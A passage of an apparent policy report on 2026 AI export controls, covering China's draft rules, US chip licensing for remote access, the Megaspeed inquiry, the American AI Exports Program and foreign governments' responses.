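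The draft was more open than Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic. China published it, defined most of the technologies by technical measures and took comments for a month. But it would barely restrict Chinese companies, because it exempts what they mainly sell. The two governments also differ on what to control. In June Washington treated access to a running model as an export, while *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that Beijing is concerned with handing over the model itself.

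The size threshold covers well-known Chinese products, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, according to Chan (2026), *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*. By contrast, Washington's 2020 drone speed limit exempted America's own best sellers. But China licenses open-source releases almost automatically, which removes most of the threshold's burden. A private sale of a large closed model to a foreign company would meet the most resistance.

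In CCTV News (2026), a ministry spokesperson said the AI controls were meant to stop criminals and hostile groups from obtaining tools that could attack critical infrastructure. That is a serious reason, much the same as Washington's concern about Mythos 5, but it doesn't explain why the same draft would ban exports of a production method for advanced solar panels and restrict the engineering of polysilicon lines that make at least 30,000 tonnes a year. China dominates solar manufacturing, and those entries are most likely meant to prevent foreign competitors from catching up.

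The spokesperson said that the changes targeted no country and that all major economies had such controls. The analyst Lian Jye Su told Chan that the draft could be a response to Western restrictions. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, had called the curbs under discussion in July a misstep that would drive customers to American companies. The October draft was meant to avoid that outcome. Within a week, a social media account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could release their models openly and license them abroad, which both companies had done for years without asking permission.

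### The argument over distillation

American officials dispute how much of the AI that China gives away is its own work. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains another model to reproduce its answers. Developers routinely distil their own models, and the practice is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

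Anthropic had made a more specific accusation in February, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), they would total 16 billion. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 900 times as many. Sixteen billion tokens of copied answers could not replace most of a model's training, but they could matter a great deal in the last stage, when a model learns to reason and use tools.

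In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official who called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers considered it one factor among several. The American companies have a commercial interest in the accusation, and they trained their own models on the work of writers who did not consent and are now suing. Using fraudulent accounts is still a breach of contract.

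On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees criticised American companies for adopting Chinese open-weight models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). In their report, the chairs call the models a security risk that would take years to remove, and cite Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them.

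The risk depends on how a company uses the model. Requests to DeepSeek's service go to servers in China, but a model downloaded to a company's own computers sends nothing to its developer unless other software lets it. A downloaded model could still have hidden flaws, which justifies keeping untested models out of power stations but is a weaker reason to exclude them from every federal contract. A wide ban would protect American developers from cheap competitors, a motive MacCarthy had suspected in July, and would impose costs on the American companies that now use the models.

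### Openness when it costs something

China's strongest argument is that Washington moved first, imposing chip controls in October 2022, before Xi's initiative and most of the Chinese controls. Article 48 of China's Export Control Law permits reciprocal measures against countries that abuse export controls. But China's restrictions have also reached countries that had little to do with American chip policy. Early in 2026, China banned dual-use exports to some Japanese companies during a dispute over the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan.

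China has not opened its own market to foreign AI either. MacCarthy notes that it has approved no American model for public use, and its officials recently told users to uninstall Anthropic's, citing surveillance risks. They had earlier urged companies to avoid Nvidia's chips, to protect domestic manufacturers. American developers do not officially serve China anyway.

China has so far kept its word on open-weight models, but it has sacrificed little by doing so. Its developers were behind, and giving models away won them users who would otherwise have paid an American company. They would lose more by giving away a model that was ahead of its rivals. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the July talks included models the companies had not yet released, and the October draft would require a licence for certain world-leading abilities. Hogue-Spears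 expects Beijing's hardest decision to be whether to allow the open release of a model as dangerous as Mythos 5, because open weights are China's most successful way of distributing AI abroad and nobody can take them back.

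## November 2026: A sales programme and new chip controls in the same week

On Monday 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department named the first 33 groups of companies that it would help to sell AI systems abroad. The same day its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), filed a rule requiring new licences for AI chips going to five countries, or to any foreign data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Both announcements used the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, as President Trump had ordered.

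### What a "full-stack" package contains

The sales programme began with Trump's order of 23 July 2025 on exporting American AI. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme, and the department announced one on the last day, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. One stated aim was to reduce other countries' dependence on AI developed by America's adversaries. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and "sometimes marred by confusion", and applications did not open until 1 April 2026.

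Only consortia of companies could apply. The U.S. Department of Commerce asked each for a package with five layers: chips and other hardware, systems for preparing and labelling data, AI models, security, and applications for particular uses (*Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals*, 2026). Salesforce, which sells business software, runs its package on its own cloud system and lets customers use Salesforce's models or other companies' (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026).

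Applicants also had to name their target markets and explain how their exports would advance American interests. Commerce checked that each proposal was complete, then consulted the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. It had received 78 applications when the window closed, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). It chose 33 consortia, which have 19 lead companies because several companies lead more than one. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake among the leaders.

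A chosen consortium gets help with sales rather than a contract. American commercial diplomats will put its package on a "menu" for foreign governments and companies, and officials will lobby for it. The consortium also gets faster reviews of its export licences and, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, priority access to federal credit. The credit may matter most to poorer buyers, who often choose the supplier whose government will lend them the money.

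Boyle and Wolfe would probably class the seller of such a package as a hegemonic exporter, as they did Turkey and China in the drone trade. A ministry that buys its hardware, models and security from one consortium will struggle to replace any of them separately. It also risks losing access overnight, as foreign users of two of Anthropic's models did in June when Washington cut them off.

Some buyers prefer to have one supplier responsible for the whole system, but Commerce seems to expect that others will not. On 30 November it opened a second route for consortia pursuing a particular foreign deal. These consortia need to supply only the layers the customer wants.

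### Pax Silica

The United States has also asked other governments to sign Pax Silica, a declaration on AI supply chains that the State Department launched in Washington in December 2025. The first signatories included Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Others, including Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India, joined over the following months.

The signatories promise to work together on everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. They will look for joint investments, reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers, and protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern". The declaration is not legally binding and does not name China, though most readers will take "countries of concern" to mean China.

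Countries that join Pax Silica get a place in these talks and a better chance of shared projects, but they are not exempt from American export licences. Brazil, by contrast, gained access to rocket parts by joining the missile regime. Singapore signed at the launch, and eleven months later BIS put it on a list of countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there might end up somewhere else.

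### Licences for rented chips

In BIS's opinion, providing computing power over the internet is not an export, so Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips that they could not buy, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

BIS left most of that opinion standing and controlled the chips that do the computing. It did not declare the opinion wrong, although its June letter to Anthropic had implied that it was. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the shipper knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo.

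The requirement also applies after a chip is sold. A data centre that bought its chips lawfully and later takes on a large Chinese customer then needs a licence, even if it got the chips from a previous owner. Data centres that already had such customers must get one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The exemption covers much of the ordinary business of companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, but it will be hard to police because the same chips can run a shopping site or train a language model, and a data centre operator cannot always see which its customer is doing.

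The control applies to chips shipped abroad, so it appears not to cover data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia might therefore try to rent them in Virginia. American officials could watch it more easily there, and an American cloud company would get the business.

In a separate part of the rule, BIS requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed. The rule also gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a chip designed by a company from a restricted country isn't an AI chip.

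BIS also repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, Biden's unenforced plan for licensing chips worldwide. Morrison Foerster notes that the repeal removes the only control BIS had written for model weights. The repeal leaves in place the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, which brings chips made in Taiwan under American law. Commerce can still restrict a model by private letter, as it did in June, but it no longer has a published threshold for doing so.

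### 758 chips

BIS defines a significant volume as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), its measure of computing power. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre may provide up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. The limit is about one sixty-sixth of the Diffusion Rule's three-year cap for a middle-group country.

| Chip | TPP | Number allowed without a licence |
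|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 5,067 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| A chip at the January 2026 limit for case-by-case sales to China | 21,000 | 571 |

Whether 757 chips is a strict limit depends on what the customer wants them for. The run that trained DeepSeek's V3 on 2,048 equally fast chips would take at least 2.7 times as long on 757. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, a common threshold in American laws, would take more than four years at full speed and about thirteen at a more realistic third of that speed. The limit keeps Chinese developers from training the largest models in any one foreign data centre, but 757 H100s would still be very useful to a company that only wants to run a finished model for its customers. At $2 per chip-hour, they would cost about $13 million a year.

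A developer might try to get round the limit by renting 700 chips in each of several places, so BIS counts "linked data centers", which share work over a network, as one. Unlinked centres are little use for training a single model, but they can still serve customers. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both the threshold and how BIS counts chips, which suggests that operators will find the calculation difficult.

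The rules for owning chips are now stricter than those for renting them. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing H200 sales to China case by case, but it kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies that want advanced chips outside China. A Chinese company could therefore find it easier to get a licence for an H200 in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur.

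### The Megaspeed inquiry

The rule came a few days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect Megaspeed of sending Nvidia chips on to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that put Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion. Assuming each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, that would buy 300,000 chips, six times the same cap.

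*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Commerce and Justice Departments published a timeline of the Megaspeed case on the day of the rule. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singapore's police. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal inquiry. Singapore has investigated whether Megaspeed made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have gone on from there. Malaysia is also looking into re-exports.

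Megaspeed rented chips to Chinese customers, which was generally lawful under the BIS opinions, although Morrison Foerster says that BIS now makes "contestable assertions" about the past legality of such arrangements. Shipping the chips to China without a licence would have been a crime, but nobody has shown publicly that Megaspeed did so, and the two departments promised only to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". The remote-access part of the rule therefore has solid evidence behind it, because it restricts something Megaspeed did openly. The case for licensing every shipment to Malaysia and Singapore rests on the suspicion that Megaspeed also shipped chips to China illegally. Investigators in three countries take that suspicion seriously, but it gives no reason to include Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

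Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the rule appeared, which is awkward for Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that Commerce had been late to restrict the sales, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, American officials delayed a security measure for diplomatic reasons, much as Chinese officials eased their magnet controls when the two presidents reached a truce.

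The dispute also explains an odd sentence in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), in which the agency announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written its rule. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this before.

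### Why American buyers are excluded

The exclusion for American buyers is the part of the rule most open to criticism as regulatory capture. It applies only to the licences for the five countries, so American cloud companies still need permission to serve large Chinese customers from data centres abroad.

| Destination of the chips | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian or French company's data centre in Malaysia | Yes |
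| An American company's data centre in Malaysia | No, with monthly reports |
| The same American data centre, if it will provide 758 H100s to Chinese companies | Yes |
| A French company's data centre in France | No |
| The same French data centre, if it will provide 758 H100s to Chinese companies | Yes |

Security is a real reason for the exclusion. An American company has to answer an American subpoena, and its managers can go to prison if they lie to BIS. When Commerce wanted to investigate Megaspeed, it needed help from Singapore's police. The large American cloud companies also tend to run their chips themselves and sell time on them, which makes the hardware less likely to disappear. The monthly reports give BIS a record of which chips went where.

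But a company's nationality is only a rough guide to whether it will smuggle. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports that the current investigations also involve Supermicro, an American server maker. A French company can buy any number of chips for a data centre in France but needs a licence to put the same chips in Malaysia, while its American competitor does not need one. Under the Diffusion Rule, companies from 18 allies could earn the same trusted status as American ones. The new exclusion covers far fewer countries, but within them only American companies qualify, however good a foreign company's guards and records are.

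The commercial effect could be large. Suppose an American and a Malaysian company each order 10,000 H100s for neighbouring sites, and BIS takes three months to decide on the Malaysian licence (both figures are invented). At $2 per chip-hour, the Malaysian company loses about $43 million in rental income while it waits, or $4,320 per chip. This loss grows with the size of the order, unlike the fixed cost of California's SB 53, so it fits Salop and Scheffman's model.

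The sales programme increases the advantage. The Malaysian company could probably shorten its wait by buying from one of the 33 consortia, whose licences get faster reviews. Commerce has therefore created a delay and is offering its chosen exporters a way to shorten it. A foreign buyer could reasonably suspect that this was the plan.

It probably was not. Commerce had been working on the sales programme for more than a year, whereas the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule while publicly at odds with Commerce over Megaspeed. Under the rule, Nvidia will lose customers and American data centres abroad will lose large Chinese clients. Officials who mainly wanted to help American sellers would have left the rental business alone. Most likely, the officials who wrote the rule wanted to close a loophole, trusted the companies they could most easily punish, and did not much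 mind that these were American.

That explains the exclusion but does not fully justify it. In the petrol dispute, the WTO objected that Washington had not seriously tried to arrange verification with foreign governments, and the same objection applies here. BIS could address it by extending the exclusion to any company that files the same reports and opens its data centres to inspection.

### Singapore and Malaysia answer

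Singapore has in effect offered to arrange this. Its government first defended the country as a "trusted international business hub" and said that it did not condone companies using their link with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). On 17 November Prime Minister Lawrence Wong went further, saying that Singapore could help the United States check how companies in Singapore use their chips (Tham 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Washington never took up India's similar proposal in the rocket-engine dispute. If BIS accepts Singapore's offer and then relaxes the licence requirement, that will be good evidence that it cared about diversion.

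Malaysia has more to lose. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that the country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Two days after BIS filed the rule, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with it. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that he was still asking Washington what the rule required, and planned to notify 117 approved projects once he had an official answer. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, but it took effect on 19 November, so the governments it singles out had no chance to influence it first.

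BIS also threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status under American export law. Malaysia complied quickly, and Hurd's distinction between fear, self-interest and legitimacy is easy to apply to its decision because Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim explained the reason. He told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its chip and electronics industries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

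Anwar said Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, but would not let it apply to Chinese or other foreign investors. This demand is separate from the licence requirement, which concerns chips entering Malaysia, so the two governments seem to be bargaining over more than smuggling. For a Malaysian official, the chip rule is now one item in a trade negotiation and would be hard to see purely as a safety measure.

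By 6 December Anwar had called the restrictions "quite worrying" and warned that they could affect tens of thousands of workers, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). He had begun talks with Wong on a joint approach and wanted the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to adopt a common position. Four of the five listed countries belong to ASEAN, so the fifth, Brazil, would have to negotiate on its own.

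## How buyers and other governments have responded

Malaysia obeyed the November chip rule while its prime minister complained about it. Many buyers of American AI similarly distrust the seller but buy the product anyway. Opinion surveys measure this distrust, but evidence about behaviour has to come from government spending and which models people use.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Between January and April 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries and 3,605 in the United States (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). Pew asked them how far they trusted four authorities to regulate the use of AI effectively. Each figure in the table is a median, the value for the middle country when all 25 are put in order.

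| Authority | A lot of trust or some | Not much trust or none |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent's own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

At least half of respondents in Nigeria, Israel, India, Kenya, South Korea, Hungary, Indonesia and South Africa trusted the United States to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025). A few days after the interviews began, Washington announced a worldwide chip licensing plan that would cap purchases by all of these countries except South Korea. People in most of the European countries surveyed distrusted the United States, although several of those countries were among the 18 allies that the plan exempted.

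Public trust therefore followed people's general view of the United States and had little to do with how the chip rules treated their country. In Turkey, 57 percent of those who liked the United States trusted it on AI, against 12 percent of those who did not. Pew's question was about regulating the use of AI, which may have made people think of privacy or fake videos rather than export licences. Wording matters too. Pew found that 44 percent of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI "effectively", but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 31 percent for a survey question about regulating it "responsibly".

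America's general reputation has since worsened. Pew surveyed 42,151 adults in 36 countries between February and May 2026, and a median of 23 percent had confidence in President Trump's handling of world affairs, against 34 percent for President Xi, according to News Times' *New survey finds decline in trust of US among key allies* (2026). WRVO (2026) reported that people in only six of the countries viewed the United States more favourably than China. These questions did not cover AI, but if trust in the United States on AI still follows general opinion, it has probably fallen as well. The United States and Israel launched a war against Iran during the interviews, which ended a month before Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models.

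Distrust of a government does not always extend to its products. In June 2026 the London consultancy Public First published a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives the percentage who trusted each country's models minus the percentage who distrusted them. Japan came first with +22, the United States second with +16, and China tenth with −8. Most of those who distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, so an American official who judged trust by the number of users would overestimate it.

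Officials' opinions matter more than the public's, but no published survey is known to have asked officials whether they trust American export rules. The closest, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, is mainly about the dangers of AI. Some indirect evidence comes from American companies, which the Commerce Department consulted about its export programme. Several raised the risk that Washington might disrupt or withdraw a service after a customer had bought it. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, thinks they were probably passing on what foreign customers had told them. The companies have a motive to raise the risk because they would like fewer restrictions, but they did so at least four months before the June order made it real.

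### What governments have spent

Governments that want to depend less on foreign AI have put public money into "sovereign AI", meaning data centres, models or datasets under their own control. Kerry's *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) counts 135 projects in some 46 countries. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) gives a later total of 184 projects in 67 countries by the end of June, up from one project in January 2023. CNAS excludes the United States and China and counts a project only if a government invests a material sum and ties it to national strategy.

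The number of countries pursuing sovereign AI makes the movement look larger than it is. Two-fifths of these countries have only one project. The ten biggest spenders account for about 90 percent of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan for nearly two-thirds, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. These totals combine money that governments have spent with money they have only announced.

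About half of the projects are known to involve an American company. More than three-fifths have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American one. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the data-centre projects, so a government that builds its own data centre to avoid American cloud companies can still depend on American chips. About half of the projects added since January 2026 have no disclosed foreign partner, compared with 37 percent of the whole list. Governments may be finding more suppliers at home or disclosing less about foreign ones.

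Most governments that build their own AI models take an open-weight model and train it further on national data instead of training one from scratch. Of the 25 projects that name their starting model, 14 use Llama, from the American company Meta. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025, but six countries now use them. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE have built on Alibaba's Qwen, and Kazakhstan had help from the Chinese developer 01.AI. Singapore and the UAE both signed Pax Silica, the American declaration on AI supply chains, without giving up Chinese models.

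The American export programme cannot offer them that combination. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, explains that a consortium may not include open-weight models from China, and that at least 51 percent of its hardware, by value, should be American. A foreign company can lead the supply of models or hardware only by exception and only in its home country, as the French developer Mistral might in France. GPPi expects that the explanation is partly that Washington has no coherent plan and partly that it wants to tie foreign governments to American products and use access as a bargaining chip.

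### Price or distrust?

Chinese models' growth on the routing service OpenRouter began before the June order, so it is weak evidence that the order drove buyers away from American suppliers. By mid-April 2026, two months before the order, Chinese developers had 52 percent of the traffic among OpenRouter's leading suppliers, up from 15 percent a year earlier, according to CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026).

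American companies also switched to Chinese models. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that these models' share of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter rose from less than 10 percent to about 60 percent in a year. American companies have little reason to fear that Washington will cut off their access, yet they moved about as far as everyone else, which suggests they switched because of price and the convenience of models that anyone can adapt.

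OpenRouter's figures also leave out most of the market, including people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, companies that buy through a cloud provider, and anyone running a downloaded model. SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* puts OpenRouter's traffic at about three trillion tokens a day, compared with 140 trillion within China. Share of tokens also differs from share of spending, because tokens from the expensive suppliers cost 10 to 30 times as much, according to CodeSOTA. If Chinese models handled 60 percent of the tokens and all the others cost ten times as much, Chinese models would account for 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 10), or 13 percent of the spending. If the others cost thirty times as much, the share would be about 5 percent.

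Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden's leaks appeared in 2013, calls distrust of American technology, companies and government a "leading factor" in the spread of sovereign AI. Chavez lists other motives, including domestic jobs and the preservation of national languages. Chatham House stresses the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad.

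About 40 percent of national AI model projects now train a model from scratch, although the results are worse than models anyone can download free. Two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, against 2.8 trillion for China's Kimi K3. CNAS says governments do this because they fear losing access to foreign suppliers. Paying more for a worse model suggests distrust, though national pride and the wish to train local engineers could lead to the same spending.

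South Korea, one of the favoured 18, has gained some independence from American AI models at low cost, but it used American chips to do so. A consortium led by the telecommunications company SK Telecom trained a 519-billion-parameter model under a government programme, partly to "reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models". It used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days, or 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost between $3.6 million and $5.4 million, excluding staff, data and failed attempts.

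### Europe builds a second GPS

The US military's Global Positioning System (GPS) is a cleaner test because it is free, so nobody needed an alternative to save money. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one until 2000, and afterward it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, although most of its governments were American allies. Russia revived GLONASS, and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars and argue that allies could never fully believe American assurances.

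Fear of denial was not Europe's only motive, since Galileo also brought contracts to its space industry. But the sequence of events supports their argument. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal. Europe continued with Galileo anyway, and the system began offering services in December 2016. Most new phones now use both systems, so Europeans still benefit from GPS but would be harmed much less if the United States denied them access to it.

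Kerry's account of the Snowden affair suggests that distrust also outlasts efforts to restore trust. President Obama reassured Americans that one surveillance programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. His administration later declassified documents, appointed independent reviewers and added safeguards for foreigners. The EU's highest court still struck down two successive agreements on sending Europeans' data to the United States. Kerry thinks the June order on Anthropic repeated the mistake by treating allies as adversaries.

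### Why AI is harder to duplicate

Galileo's engineers could work towards a fixed goal because a navigation satellite that works well today will still be useful in ten years, but an AI model goes out of date in months. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of the most advanced training runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, while better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability roughly every eight months.

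Suppose the leading model costs $200 million to train today. If the cost of matching a given model keeps falling and the cost of training the leading model keeps rising at current rates, in three years another country could match today's model for about $9 million, but the leading model would cost about $2.8 billion. A determined government could therefore get an old model cheaply but would hardly ever catch up with the leader. These estimates come from outsiders and may be too high, because developers seldom publish their costs. If they are too high, money is a smaller obstacle and the developers' unpublished methods are a larger one, which is no easier for a latecomer to overcome.

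The final training run is a small part of the expense. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. Britain's Isambard-AI, one of the larger public AI computers, uses about five megawatts. Almost every buyer has to get its chips from American designers, and CNAS cannot envisage any national computing project outside China doing without American technology in the near term.

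Talent is even scarcer. Research staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a leading model, and they tend to go where the largest computers are. Britain trained many of them, and DeepMind was founded there but is now American-owned. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, according to a Stanford figure that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. This trend favours other countries, but researchers who stay at home still need computers to work on.

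### What a smaller country can afford

A country can protect its most important services without matching the leaders. The costs below are Woodward and Rogoyski's rough estimates.

| Step | Cost | Protects against | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run open-weight or licensed models in domestic data centres | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of a foreign service | Chips come from abroad |
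| Adapt an open-weight model to national languages | Under $10 million a model | Neglect by foreign developers | The next version depends on a foreign developer |
| Test models independently and train staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Buying models nobody can judge | Closed models need the developer's cooperation |
| Control national data by law | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive records | American cloud companies must still obey American law |

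Running a backup model requires expensive hardware as well as the downloaded weights. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, far more than the minimum needed to hold its weights in memory. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, including a share of the server, that is about $2.6 million. A ministry could afford one such system, but a whole civil service would need many. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves, since a hosting service can also close, and to practise switching to the backup. They note that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly tells American security agencies to use several suppliers and keep control of their own systems.

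Keeping all data in the country carries its own risks. Iranian strikes in 2026 disabled two of Amazon's three data centres in the UAE, disrupting banks and payments. Emirati data rules had limited the use of backups abroad, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026). CNAS concludes that governments should focus less on where data is stored and more on whether services can survive a crisis. American cloud companies would profit if governments followed that advice, but the strikes are good evidence for it.

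Buyers still cannot get access to the best closed models if Washington refuses, whatever they spend. Britain is expanding its public computing twentyfold by 2030, but Woodward and Rogoyski judge that its remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic. They want dependent countries to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. The Netherlands and Taiwan have bargaining power because they are home to ASML and TSMC, and Washington needs both governments to keep its chip controls working. The UAE obtained a large American-backed AI campus by accepting American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China.

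Buyers can also abuse safety rules. Chavez notes that the European Commission now scores cloud services partly on how little they depend on technology from outside the EU, and that some sovereignty requirements in allied countries act as trade barriers. A European company that wins a contract because of such rules has the same kind of interest in them as an American company that gains from an export licence, so the five tests apply to Europe too.

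### Rules from governments with less to sell

The UN secretary-general and the British government, neither with a dominant AI industry to protect, each proposed an international agreement on AI in late November 2026. On 23 November the secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for the risks of AI, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to commit to human control of AI, reporting of dangers and accidents, outside testing, and uses that benefit the public.

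It is too early for polls on either proposal, but there are hints that people are more willing to trust rules from authors with few sales at stake. In Pew's survey, more people trusted the EU to regulate AI than trusted America or China, and Public First found that Japanese models were the most trusted abroad. Such authors have less reason to disguise a sales strategy as a safety rule, so their stated purpose is easier to believe. But a third or fewer of Mexicans, Argentines and Brazilians trusted the EU, and respondents may simply like Europe and Japan better than America or China. Britain also has some commercial interest, because it wants AI companies to invest there.

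UN General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, and the United States and China can each veto action in the Security Council, so neither body can compel the leading sellers. The Arms Trade Treaty shows that a rule can still be widely adopted without American sponsorship. The General Assembly adopted it by majority vote in 2013, with stricter terms than the drone declaration that the United States wrote three years later. More than 110 countries have joined, including China. The United States, the largest arms exporter, signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Russia did not sign.

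The G20 gives Britain a better chance of reaching the states that Finnemore and Sikkink call critical, because the United States and China are both members. Neither signed November's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, and the United States has not joined China's new AI organisation. But the G20 works by consensus, so either leading seller could weaken the text, as governments weakened the drone declaration in 2016.

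Britain can also give buyers information about AI models that does not come from the seller. In July 2026, its AI Security Institute and the institute's American counterpart tested Kimi K3. The model completed a simulated break-in to a company network in one attempt out of ten, whereas the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. Such results would be more useful if the institute had a guaranteed right to test closed models.

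Burnham has not yet bound Britain to the standards he wants others to accept. A parliamentary committee called in September for a British AI law, but he indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. By contrast, the United States imposed conditions on its own drone sales in 2015 before it asked other exporters to sign anything. A British law requiring outside testing would be better evidence of Britain's sincerity than chairing a summit, though it would lose the country some goodwill among AI companies.
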